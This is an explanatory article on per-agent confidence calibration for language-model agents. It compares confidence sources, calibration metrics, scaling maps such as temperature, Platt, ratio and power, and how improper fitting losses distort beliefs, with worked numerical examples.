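# Per-agent confidence calibration: fitting a scaling parameter for each model, and how the fitting loss can go wrong

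## Confidence, belief and why each model needs its own correction

Confidence calibration adjusts a forecaster's stated probabilities to match how often the forecaster is right. Weather forecasters took up the problem early, and in 1950 Glenn Brier published a way to score probability forecasts. Much of the current work concerns large language models, which will give a probability for almost any answer when asked. Those probabilities are often wrong, in ways that differ between models, so per-agent confidence calibration fits a small correction for each model separately, using a record of that model's past answers.

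An agent is one model instance that gives an answer and a confidence c in that answer, a number between 0 and 1. The outcome y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The correction turns c into a belief b, which an observer uses as the probability that the answer is correct. A scaling parameter is a number, fitted for one agent, that sets how c becomes b.

### Where the numbers come from

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked for a whole number from 0 to 100 at the end of each of 200 multiple-choice questions, and explained that 100 meant complete certainty and 25 a random guess among four options. This works with any model, including those available only through a company's paid interface. But the number is itself generated text, and it may depend on the wording of the prompt as much as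 on the difficulty of the question. Stated confidences can also break the rules of probability. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to spread their confidence over all the options of a question, and rescaled the replies that did not add up to 1.

Token probabilities are another source of confidence estimates. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picking one. Averaging these probabilities over an answer gives a confidence estimate without prompting the model for one. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, recorded them at every step of an agent's work, including tool calls, because an early mistake can make the final step wrong even when its token probabilities are high. However, many commercial providers do not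 release token probabilities. They also depend on wording as well as content, so a true statement phrased unusually can score low.

The last common source of confidence scores is agreement among repeated samples. If a model is asked the same question twenty times and fourteen runs end in the same answer, that answer gets a confidence of 0.7. This takes twenty runs instead of one, and it needs a rule for when two answers count as the same, which is easy for multiple choice and hard for essays or programs. It also gives a confidence of 1 to any mistake the model makes every time.

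The outcome needs a source too. For a quiz it is the answer key, and for a program it is usually a set of tests that the program must pass. Calibration always depends on how the answers are marked. In *MARGIN*, Armstrong (2026) scored the same programs against the original tests and then against a longer list of tests. The answers and confidences stayed the same, but a program that had passed could now fail.

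### Two senses of belief

The word "belief" has two meanings in this literature. In one, used by Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, a belief is what the agent itself holds true. They show a model a medical statement, such as that terbutaline is indicated for asthma, and offer the options "correct", "incorrect" and "neither". They measure the model's belief from the probabilities of the option tokens, then track how it shifts after the model receives a summary of other models' answers. They describe the probabilities as uncalibrated, which is not a problem here because they study how opinions spread, not how often they are right.

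In the other sense the belief belongs to the observer. It is the probability that the answer is correct, given that this particular agent reported this particular number:

b = P(y = 1 | agent i reported c)

Suppose a friend is right half the time when they say "I'm certain." An observer who hears this should give the claim a probability of 0.5, even though the friend is certain.

Per-agent calibration produces a belief held by the observer. Armstrong leaves the models' weights and behaviour alone and changes only how a coordinator, the program that collects their answers, interprets their confidence. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the stated score as "one noisy observation" to learn from. The observer needs only the score and its track record, so nobody has to settle whether a language model really believes anything.

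### Measuring the errors

Calibration means agreement between belief and frequency: of the answers held at 70%, about 70% are correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, sort N answers into bins by confidence (ten bins of equal width is common), find the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin k by the number of answers nₖ in it:

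ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − mean confidenceₖ|

An ECE of zero is perfect, although the value depends somewhat on the choice of bins. The ECE of raw confidences can be far higher. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, Zhang, Xiong and Wu found an ECE of 0.454 for stated confidence and 0.424 for token probabilities from the agent's last step, so using token probabilities instead did not help much. ECE does not show the direction of the error. To measure that, researchers report mean confidence minus accuracy over all answers, which is positive for an overconfident agent and negative for an underconfident one.

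Discrimination is a different property. It measures how well the numbers separate correct answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high or low the numbers are overall. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher number than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

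An agent's confidence estimates can be well calibrated but barely distinguish successes from failures. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models judge finished software fixes written by another instance of the same model. GPT-5.2-Codex gave the fixes an average 73% chance of success, but only 35% worked. Fitting a logistic curve to its estimates cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. The corrected estimates still did little to separate working fixes from failed ones, because their AUROC was 0.58 and no rescaling that preserves the order of the estimates can change it.

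Fitting a correction requires a loss, a penalty for each pair of belief and outcome that the fitting procedure tries to make small on average. Two are standard:

Brier score: (b − y)²

Log loss: −y ln b − (1 − y) ln(1 − b)

Both are proper losses, meaning their expected value is lowest when b equals the true probability. If an agent states a confidence of 0.9 on each of ten answers and gets six right, an observer can adopt the 0.9 or correct it to 0.6.

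| | Brier, right answer | Brier, wrong answer | Brier, average | Log loss, right answer | Log loss, wrong answer | Log loss, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.98 |
| b = 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.67 |

The correction raises the loss on each of the six right answers and lowers it by more on the four wrong ones. The log loss grows without limit as belief in a false answer approaches 1, while the Brier score never exceeds 1.

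Guessing at random among four options with a stated confidence of 25% gives an average Brier score of 0.1875. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that five of their fifteen models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 even though it answered 55% of the questions correctly. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.103.

### Two agents whose errors cancel

Fitting one correction to all the agents together would require less data from each agent and leave fewer parameters to get wrong. In a simplified hypothetical example, two agents each answer 100 questions and state 0.7 confidence every time.

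| | Answers | Stated confidence | Correct | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 100 | 0.7 | 50 | +0.20 |
| Agent B | 100 | 0.7 | 90 | −0.20 |
| Pooled | 200 | 0.7 | 140 | 0 |

A is badly overconfident and B is just as badly underconfident, but these errors cancel when their answers are pooled. Of the 200 answers at 70% confidence, exactly 70% are correct, and the ECE is zero.

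A shared correction cannot fix this, because its only input is c. It must map A's 0.7 and B's 0.7 to the same b, and the best single value is the original 0.7, which gives an average Brier score of 0.21. Separate corrections give 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B, which lowers the average to 0.17. The reduction of 0.04 is the square of 0.2, the gap between the shared belief and each agent's accuracy.

The failure matters most when the observer has to choose between answers. If A and B answer a question differently, the shared correction gives both answers the same belief, while the separate corrections strongly favour B's. Over the pooled answers, the separate corrections raise AUROC from 0.5 to about 0.74, and the whole gain comes from knowing which agent gave each answer. The shared belief also depends on the mix of agents. If B is withdrawn, the answers believed at 70% are right half the time, although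 neither agent has changed.

Pooled calibration means that P(y = 1 | b = p) = p over the mixture of agents present. Per-agent calibration is a stronger condition, requiring P(y = 1 | b = p, agent i) = p for every agent i. Pooled figures are common in reported results. Armstrong, for example, fits a correction for each model but computes ECE over all the models' answers together, so a low ECE does not by itself show that each model is well calibrated.

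### How far apart current models are

Agents A and B are only slightly exaggerated. In *EarthRecord*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models how land had changed over four decades of satellite images, and collected a confidence with every answer. The table below shows results for six of the models on the questions that required mapping the change from the images, except for the AUROC column, which covers a wider set of the benchmark's questions.

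| Model | Mean confidence | Correct | Gap in points | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.63 | 78.8% | −16 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.62 | 77.9% | −16 | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.84 | 88.6% | −5 | 0.79 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 0.82 | 64.3% | +18 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.91 | 66.1% | +25 | 0.67 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.82 | 55.0% | +27 | 0.70 |

An equal mixture of Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash would have a mean confidence of 0.77 and an accuracy of about 72%. That looks like mild overconfidence and describes neither model. (ECE would catch more of the error here than in the invented case, because the two models' confidences mostly fall in different bins.)

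Fixed thresholds work no better. Across the wider set of questions, Opus 5.5 was right 79% of the time when its confidence was below 0.7, while GPT-6 Luna was right 80.5% of the time when its confidence was 0.9 or above. A rule that accepts only answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 would reject those Opus 5.5 answers and keep the GPT-6 Luna ones, even though the two groups are almost equally accurate.

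The spread can be much wider on a harder task. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) asked models to name the person who wrote a given text. When stating a confidence of 25% or more, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person 86.6% of the time, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so 7.4% of the time. DeepSeek's mean confidence was 43% and its accuracy was 5%.

Differences in ability may explain some of this, since weaker models would be right less often even if all models stated similar confidence. But a test by Michael and colleagues suggests that models also use the confidence scale differently. Their models guessed a person's age at death from sex and current age, then gave the probability that the guess would land within a set number of years. Official life tables supply the true probability. Claude Haiku 3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did almost equally well, at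 53% and 54%, but Haiku's mean confidence was 80% and Sonnet's was 50%. Both models are old now, but the comparison is unusually clean.

In a mixed group of models, higher raw confidence can even go with lower accuracy. Across 18 models on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, Armstrong found a correlation of −0.69 between a model's mean confidence and its accuracy. When one model had solved a task and another had failed it, the more confident model was the correct one 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, concludes that for several models stated confidence is informative "mainly about which model was asked". That study used only three short texts, so its numbers deserve little weight, but its conclusion fits the larger studies fairly well.

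Models from the same developer can err in opposite directions. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were underconfident on the satellite questions, but in the software experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, the older Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% success when the actual rate was 27%. A model's calibration also varies with the kind of question. Gemini 3 Flash was 25 points overconfident at mapping from images, but only about 2 points overconfident on questions it could compute directly from the satellite record. A correction is therefore specific to a model version and a kind of work.

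### Fitting needs known outcomes

None of these errors can be detected from confidence alone. Agents A and B give the same confidence values, and only their marked answers distinguish them. Fitting a correction for an agent therefore requires a record of that agent's (c, y) pairs, and a person or an automated process has to supply each y.

Marking answers is easy for programs with tests, but for longer work each example requires running the agent through the whole task and having a person check the result. Fitting a separate correction for each agent makes the shortage of marked answers worse, because each agent needs its own set. With 50 marked answers, an observed accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 6.5 points, which is larger than the miscalibration of GPT-6.1 Sol in the table above.

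A model can do the marking instead. Zhang, Xiong and Wu used one as a judge and checked a sample of its verdicts against human experts, who agreed with it 90–95% of the time. The judge's remaining errors still distort the correction. If a judge gets one verdict in ten wrong, equally often for correct and incorrect answers, an agent that is right 90% of the time will appear to be right 82% of the time. The fitted belief will settle near 0.82, and marking more answers with the same judge will not bring it closer to 0.90.

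## The functions that turn confidence into belief

A record of marked answers shows how often an agent was right, but only at the confidence levels it used. To get a belief for the next answer, an observer needs a function from confidence c to belief b. The usual approach is to pick a formula with one or two parameters and fit them to the record.

Several of these formulas work on log-odds:

logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c))

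A confidence of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, and its log-odds are ln 9, about 2.2. A confidence of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, and anything lower has negative log-odds. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns log-odds back into a probability.

| Map | Formula | Neutral value | Effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | b = sigmoid(logit(c) / T) | T = 1 | Toward 0.5 or away from it, never across |
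| Odds factor | b = sigmoid(logit(c) + ln θ) | θ = 1 | All up or all down |
| Platt scaling | b = sigmoid(a · logit(c) + d) | a = 1, d = 0 | Changes both spread and level |
| Ratio | b = γc, clipped to 1 | γ = 1 | All up or all down, in proportion |
| Power | b = c^k | k = 1 | All up or all down, with 0 and 1 fixed |

At the neutral value, b equals c for every c.

**Temperature** moves every confidence toward 0.5 when T is above 1 and away from 0.5 when T is below 1. Temperature scaling can go badly wrong for an agent that is overconfident at low confidence levels, such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in the authorship test. It takes a T of about 0.1 to turn that agent's mean confidence of 0.43 into its accuracy of 0.05, but the same T turns a confidence of 0.6 into 0.99.

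**The odds factor** multiplies the odds by θ at every confidence level, including 0.5. With θ = 0.5, a confidence of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes a belief of 0.82 (4.5 to 1), and a confidence of 0.5 (even odds) becomes a belief of 0.33 (1 to 2).

**Platt scaling** includes both of these maps as special cases. Setting d = 0 gives temperature scaling, with a = 1/T, and setting a = 1 gives the odds factor, with d = ln θ. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) therefore concludes that the correction usually need not be restricted to a temperature. This is sound advice if the record is large enough to fit two parameters.

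"Platt scaling" also refers to a slightly different formula. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, apply the sigmoid to the raw confidence, b = sigmoid(αc + β). No choice of α and β gives b = c everywhere. With α = 4 and β = −2, b is close to c when c is near 0.5, but a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.83. The advantage of this version is that it can handle a confidence of exactly 1, whose log-odds are infinite.

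**The ratio** is the easiest map to explain. It multiplies the agent's stated confidence by γ and clips the result at 1. If γ is 0.6, belief is 60% of the stated confidence, so it can never exceed 0.6. The clipping causes trouble for underconfident agents. An agent that states 0.7 confidence and is right 90% of the time needs γ = 1.29, which turns every confidence above 0.78 into complete certainty. A single wrong answer in that range makes the log loss infinite.

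**The power** multiplies the logarithm of the confidence by k, since ln b = k ln c. It looks like a relative of temperature, and it is. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, write temperature scaling as a power followed by a rescaling, which for a single confidence is

b = c^(1/T) / (c^(1/T) + (1 − c)^(1/T))

The rescaling makes the probabilities of "right" and "wrong" add up to 1 again and keeps belief on the same side of 0.5 as the confidence. The plain power has no rescaling, so a large enough exponent can bring a confidence of 0.9 arbitrarily close to 0.

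### Where the maps came from

In 1999 John Platt fitted a logistic curve to the scores of support vector machines, a type of classifier whose output is not a probability. In 2017 Guo, Pleiss and colleagues compared several corrections on neural networks that classified images and documents, in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. A single temperature did surprisingly well, cutting the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for one network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories. Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of temperature for calibration, but Mattei and Loureiro trace it back to the statistician David Cox. In 1958 Cox used it to test whether a set of probabilities was calibrated, and his null hypothesis was the value that leaves probabilities unchanged.

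Temperature scaling is well regarded largely because of its results on classifiers like these, and those results only partly carry over to agents. A classifier with 100 categories assigns a probability to each, so raising T moves its top probability toward 1/100, whereas an agent that reports one number has only two possible outcomes, right and wrong, so raising T moves that number toward 1/2.

### An agent that says 0.9 and is right 40% of the time

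Suppose an agent states a confidence of 0.9 on every answer in its record, and 40% of them are correct. The observer wants a function that turns 0.9 into 0.4.

For the ratio, γ = 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.44. For the odds factor, odds of 9 to 1 must become 2 to 3, so θ = (2/3) / 9 = 0.074. For the power, k = ln 0.4 / ln 0.9 ≈ 8.7.

For temperature there is no solution. The table shows what happens as T rises.

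| T | Belief | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Infinite | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Every increase in T lowers the loss, so the best temperature is infinite and the belief becomes 0.5. A belief of 0.4 would have a loss of 0.67, but no temperature produces that belief. In practice, the fitting program stops at the upper limit its programmer chose. With a limit of 100, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.505 and a confidence of 0.6 becomes 0.501.

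Platt scaling has the opposite problem, which is too many solutions. Any a and d that satisfy 2.2a + d = −0.41 will turn a confidence of 0.9 into a belief of 0.4, and data from one confidence level can't determine which pair is right. One solution has a = 0, which gives a belief of 0.4 whatever the agent's confidence.

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proved the general result about temperature. If all of an agent's confidences are above 0.5 and its accuracy is below 0.5, then every temperature leaves an ECE larger than 0.5 minus the accuracy. Shen then tested eleven small open models on school science questions (ARC-Challenge) and on questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), with 200 marked answers for fitting in each case. In eight of the 22 combinations of model and task, the fitted temperature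 ran into the search limit of 100. Here are two of them:

| Model and task | Accuracy | ECE, raw | ECE, temperature | ECE, Platt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B, ARC-Challenge | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.283 | 0.060 |

The floors are 0.245 and 0.276, so temperature did about as well as it possibly could.

These models are old and tiny, and an agent that gets most of its answers right will never reach this floor. But strong models do reach it on hard tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its software fixes a 73% chance of success when 35% of them worked, which puts it in much the same position as the agent in the example. Results from Zhang and colleagues on HLE, a set of extremely difficult questions, also fit the pattern, although their paper does not mention a floor. After temperature scaling, the token probabilities from the agent's last step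 still had an ECE of 0.436 and a Brier score of 0.278, not far from the 0.25 that a belief of 0.5 always gets, whether the answer is right or wrong.

The fitted temperature can also fall to zero. Mattei and Loureiro show that this happens when a classifier gets every answer in the fitting set right. An agent whose confidences are all above 0.5 would then get a belief of 1 on everything. A short record can be perfect by chance. An agent that is right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of getting ten out of ten. Mattei and Loureiro suggest capping the parameter or adding a little smoothing.

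### Confidence levels with no data

The ratio, the odds factor and the power all fit the example agent's record perfectly. Suppose the agent's next answer has a confidence of 0.6 or 0.99, neither of which it has used before.

| Map | Fitted value | Belief at 0.6 | Belief at 0.9 | Belief at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Infinite | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ratio | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
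| Odds factor | 0.074 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Power | 8.7 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.92 |

At a confidence of 0.6, the ratio gives a belief more than twenty times as large as the power does, and at 0.99 it gives one less than half as large. A thousand more answers at 0.9 would not help choose between the two. The choice of map is therefore an assumption about how the agent behaves at confidence levels nobody has tested, and it is easy to make without noticing.

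Only answers at other confidence levels can test the choice of function. If the agent were right 30% of the time when it said 0.6, the ratio would be close and the power would be far off. Platt scaling could then fit both levels exactly, with a = 0.25 and d = −0.95.

Unfortunately, language models tend not to use the other levels. In Shen's experiments, the median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tasks. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026), a small model scored its own answers to 10,705 questions using only eight different values. For agents like these, the formula mostly determines the belief assigned to an unusually low confidence.

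A confidence of exactly 1 also needs care, because models often report complete certainty. The odds factor, the power and any finite temperature all leave it at 1. Avoiding infinite log-odds requires replacing the 1 with a slightly smaller number first. With the example's θ, the belief is 0.88 if that number is 0.99, and 0.99 if it is 0.999. For an agent that reports 100% most of the time, the choice of this number matters as much as the choice of map.

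### What happens to the order of the answers

Each of these maps is increasing when its parameter (a in Platt scaling) is positive and finite, so answers the agent was more confident in also get higher beliefs. AUROC depends only on this order, so it does not change. Shen also points out that every cut-off on belief accepts exactly the same answers as some cut-off on the original confidence. Rescaling therefore only lets an observer read a cut-off as a probability, and cannot help the observer find one agent's mistakes.

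Some fits don't preserve the order of the confidences, and these all make the result worse or signal a problem. Clipping a ratio at 1 creates ties, and an infinite temperature makes all the values equal. A negative slope a in Platt scaling reverses the order, which is right for an agent that is more often wrong when it is more confident. Such agents may exist, but with a short record a negative slope is at least as likely to be noise. All 22 of Shen's fitted slopes were positive.

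Separate corrections are useful because they can change the order of confidences between agents. Suppose the example agent disagrees on a question with an underconfident agent that reports 0.7 and is right 90% of the time. Raw confidence favours the example agent by 0.9 to 0.7. After correction the beliefs are 0.4 and 0.9, so the observer takes the second agent's answer. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) relies on the same property, using calibrated confidences to compare how accurate different models are likely to be on a given problem.

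The choice of map can also decide these contests. Suppose the example agent reports 0.6 and the observer's belief in a rival's answer is 0.2. The example agent wins by 0.27 to 0.2 with the ratio but loses with the odds factor or the power.

### Richer maps and their cost in data

One way to avoid assuming a shape for the function is to divide the confidence scale into bands and use the observed accuracy in each band as the belief. Armstrong's *MARGIN* uses confidence bands. However, each band's estimate is based only on the answers in that band. Fifty marked answers spread evenly over ten bands leave five per band, and an accuracy of 40% measured on five answers has a standard error of 22 percentage points. Fitting a separate temperature for each band has the same weakness, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that this approach needs more data and risks overfitting.

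Isotonic regression lets the data choose the bands, by fitting the best step function that never goes down. In Shen's comparison it was about as well calibrated as Platt scaling, but it merged an average of 20.2 distinct confidence levels into 5.3, and in the worst cases into one. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* likewise reports that bands and isotonic regression came within 0.01 to 0.02 of Platt scaling's ECE. On this evidence a two-parameter curve gives up very little, at least at the confidence levels models actually use. (Neither comparison included the ratio or the power.)

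Adding parameters can make calibration worse. Guo and colleagues tried matrix scaling, which mixes the scores of all the categories and needs about 10,000 parameters for CIFAR-100. One network had an ECE of 16.5% before scaling. A single temperature lowered that to 1.3%, but matrix scaling raised it from 16.5% to 25.5%, even though it was fitted on 5,000 images.

A more modest extension gives each kind of work its own parameters. Shen compared three ways of doing this with temperature, on the 14 combinations where temperature was able to work:

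| Temperatures fitted | Mean ECE |
|---|---|
| One for everything | 0.157 |
| One per task | 0.155 |
| One per model and task | 0.072 |

Shen reads this as showing that knowing the model halves the error. That is a bit too generous, since no single temperature per model was tested across both tasks. Such a temperature might have done poorly, because the best value for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on the science questions and 8.94 on TruthfulQA.

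*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) added an offset to Platt scaling for each source of forecasting questions, with a penalty to keep the offsets small. Calibration gave no clear overall gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5, ordinary Platt scaling added 0.72 points on a 100-point accuracy index, and the version with offsets added 0.98. Murphy also pulled forecasts toward 0.5 when repeated runs disagreed, which is close to using a temperature that depends on the question. In the test that varied the number of runs, cross-validation set this pull to zero.

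Zollo and Zemel fit a separate scale and shift for each part of a single answer, then average the results. Their robot controllers choose values for several parts of a movement at once, and opening a gripper is far more common in the training demonstrations than rotating a wrist.

All of these maps still start from reported confidence or token probabilities for the answer. Trajectory-feature calibrators also use what happened along the way. Zhang and colleagues compute 48 features from the token probabilities at every step of an agent's run, such as how confidence changes between steps, how unstable it is within a step, and how it looks at the beginning and end. A logistic formula combines them:

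b = sigmoid(w₁x₁ + … + w₄₈x₄₈ + w₀)

This kind of map can improve discrimination because it can assign different beliefs to two runs that end with the same confidence. On GPQA, the version that drops uninformative features had an AUROC of 0.706, compared with 0.610 for temperature-scaled last-step token probabilities. Its ECE was lower, at 0.102 compared with 0.139.

The most striking result is on HLE, where ECE fell from 0.436 to 0.031. Most of that drop probably comes from the formula's constant, w₀, rather than from the features. The constant can lower every belief at once, and temperature scaling has no equivalent. AUROC rose only from 0.628 to 0.644. The baselines did not include Platt scaling of the last-step confidence, which would have been the natural comparison.

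The method is more demanding than fitting one number, since it needs token probabilities and Zhang and colleagues used up to 500 labeled runs for each dataset. A calibrator may also do poorly on a different kind of task. One trained on the factual questions of SimpleQA did slightly better on HotpotQA, another factual dataset, than one trained on HotpotQA itself (an ECE of 0.070 against 0.082). On GPQA, however, its ECE was 0.304, about three times that of the calibrator trained on GPQA.

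With open models, a calibrator can use the network's internal state. Alves and Vermeersch fitted 2,305 parameters to a small model's internal state at the end of each answer and got an AUROC of about 0.88, compared with 0.80 for token probabilities. But the scores had an ECE of 0.22, so they would still need one of the simple maps afterwards.

King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* that marked runs are expensive and become outdated as agents and tools change, so their method doesn't use them. Instead, a language model breaks the claim that the agent succeeded into smaller claims, rates each one against the record of the run, and multiplies the ratings. Each estimate costs 4 to 7 cents. On three benchmarks, these estimates were better calibrated than those from asking a model directly how confident it was that the agent had succeeded. But without marked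 runs, the method cannot detect a consistent bias in its ratings.

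## Losses that punish confident falsehoods

The meaning of a fitted belief depends on the loss used to fit the scaling parameter. Some of the obvious losses that punish confident falsehoods and little else produce beliefs that are no longer probabilities. Such losses are appealing because confident falsehoods do the most damage.

Any loss can be checked in the same way. Take a group of answers that the observer cannot tell apart, each correct with probability p, and give them all the same belief b. The expected loss is

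p × (loss if right) + (1 − p) × (loss if wrong)

The loss rewards the belief b that makes the expected loss smallest. With a proper loss, no belief does better than b = p. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) calls the loss strictly proper if every other belief does worse.

### Charging only for belief in falsehoods

A one-sided loss charges for belief in false answers and nothing for disbelief in true ones. The simplest is (1 − y)b, with expected value

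(1 − p)b

For every p below 1, this loss grows with b, so the optimum is b = 0. In this collapse, an agent that is right 99 times in 100 gets the same belief as one that is always wrong. Replacing b with b² or −ln(1 − b) does not help, because the minimum is still at zero when disbelief is not penalized.

One false answer in the record is enough to cause the collapse. A fitted ratio or odds factor falls to zero, and a fitted power grows without limit. If an agent's confidences are all above 0.5, a fitted temperature goes to infinity and every belief becomes 0.5, which is a less obvious collapse.

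If a loss has several terms, the check has to be done on their sum. Sulc built one such loss in 2026, with three terms based on the logic of belief.

### Charging in proportion on both sides

The natural repair is to charge for disbelief in true answers as well, with a weight w on falsehoods:

w(1 − y)b + y(1 − b)

The expected loss is p + b[w(1 − p) − p]. This is linear in b, so a moderate belief is never better than both extremes. The best belief is 0 if p is below w/(1 + w) and 1 if p is above it. This threshold is 0.5 when w = 1 and 0.83 when w = 5.

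With w = 1, this loss is the absolute gap between belief and outcome. Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time. A belief of 0.7 has an average gap of 0.42 (0.3 on the right answers and 0.7 on the wrong ones), while a belief of 1 has an average gap of only 0.30. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) shows that replacing each belief with the one this loss rewards turns the loss into the ordinary error rate. An observer can therefore use it to learn whether an answer's probability of being right is above or below 0.5, but not how far it is from 0.5.

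### Squared and logarithmic charges

The Brier score has an expected value of p(1 − b)² + (1 − p)b². Its slope as b changes is

2(b − p)

This is negative below p and positive above it, so the lowest point is at b = p. For log loss the slope is

(b − p) / (b(1 − b))

which changes sign at the same place. Both losses are strictly proper. The denominator makes log loss much steeper when belief is close to 0 or 1.

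Now suppose someone wants to be tougher on falsehoods and multiplies the Brier score's charge for them by w. The expected loss becomes p(1 − b)² + w(1 − p)b², and setting its slope to zero gives

b = p / (p + w(1 − p))

With p = 0.8 and w = 5, the best belief is 0.8 / 1.8 = 0.44, so the observer rates an answer with an 80% chance of being right as more likely wrong than right.

The weight divides the true odds by w, so with w = 5, odds of 4 to 1 become 4 to 5. Fitting the correct belief and then dividing its odds by w gives the same result. Weighting the log loss gives the same optimum. Brehmer and Gneiting give the general rule for outcomes on a continuous scale, where the optimum is the true distribution multiplied by the weights and rescaled. Armstrong's theorem on unequal updates deals with a similar shift in corrections that learn from one answer at a time.

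| Loss | Best belief at p = 0.5 | At p = 0.8 | At p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear, w = 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Brier or log loss | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Squared, falsehoods × 5 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

The weighted squared loss is the least harmful of the improper ones. Anyone who knows w can recover p by multiplying the reported odds by w. If all agents have the same w, the order of their confidences is also unchanged, so an observer who only picks the most believable answer would pick the same one. With the one-sided and linear losses, neither p nor the order can be recovered.

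### How hard the proper losses already hit

It is easy to assume that a loss which treats both outcomes fairly must be soft on confident falsehoods. The charges on a false answer suggest otherwise:

| Belief in the false answer | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 |

When an answer is wrong, raising the belief in it from 0.9 to 0.99 doubles the log loss, from 2.30 to 4.61, but increases the Brier score by only about a fifth. When the answer is right, the same change lowers the log loss by only 0.095. The higher belief therefore reduces the total log loss only if there are more than 24 right answers for every wrong one. For the Brier score, there must be more than 17.

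Log loss may be too harsh. Dimitriadis and colleagues compare four forecasts of solar flares, one of which has an infinite average log loss. A single outcome that a forecast had ruled out is enough to make the average infinite. The same forecast has a better Brier score than one of the others, 0.184 to 0.193. They also quote the economist Reinhard Selten's objection that log loss makes it "an unforgivable sin" to call a very improbable event impossible. Infinite losses are a practical problem for agents that often report complete certainty, and the Brier score avoids them.

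### The cost of an error belongs in the threshold

People usually give falsehoods extra weight because acting on one does a lot of harm. That harm depends on the observer's situation and has no bearing on how often the agent is right.

Suppose that accepting a true answer gains 1, accepting a false one loses λ, and declining to answer scores 0. Accepting has an expected value of p − λ(1 − p), which is positive when

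p > λ / (1 + λ)

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) derives this rule for models that learn when to abstain. The formula is the same as the one for the linear loss's switching point, with λ in place of w. The 0 or 1 that a linear loss produces is a decision to reject or accept.

An answer with a belief of 0.8 is worth accepting if a mistake has a cost of 3, which puts the threshold at 0.75, but not if the cost is 5, which raises the threshold to 0.83. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (Ferrer and Ramos, 2024) describes the general version, in which the observer combines one set of probabilities with whatever costs apply and takes the action with the lowest expected cost.

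If the acceptance threshold already reflects the penalty for accepting a wrong answer, putting that penalty into the loss as well counts it twice. An observer that fits beliefs with w = 5 and then applies the 0.83 threshold accepts an answer only if it has at least a 96% chance of being right. The observer would reject answers that are right 95% of the time, even though accepting them is clearly worthwhile. Leaving the threshold at 0.5 would avoid the double counting, but then the beliefs would work for only one size of penalty.

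He and colleagues make the same point about fixed penalties in training, where changing the penalty generally means retraining the model. They instead state the required accuracy in the prompt and train one model to abstain accordingly. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, a small model's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, averaged over eight benchmarks. The prompt therefore gave some control over accuracy, which an earlier attempt had failed to achieve, but 81% is still well short of the 90% target. With a calibrated belief, the observer can change the threshold without training anything.

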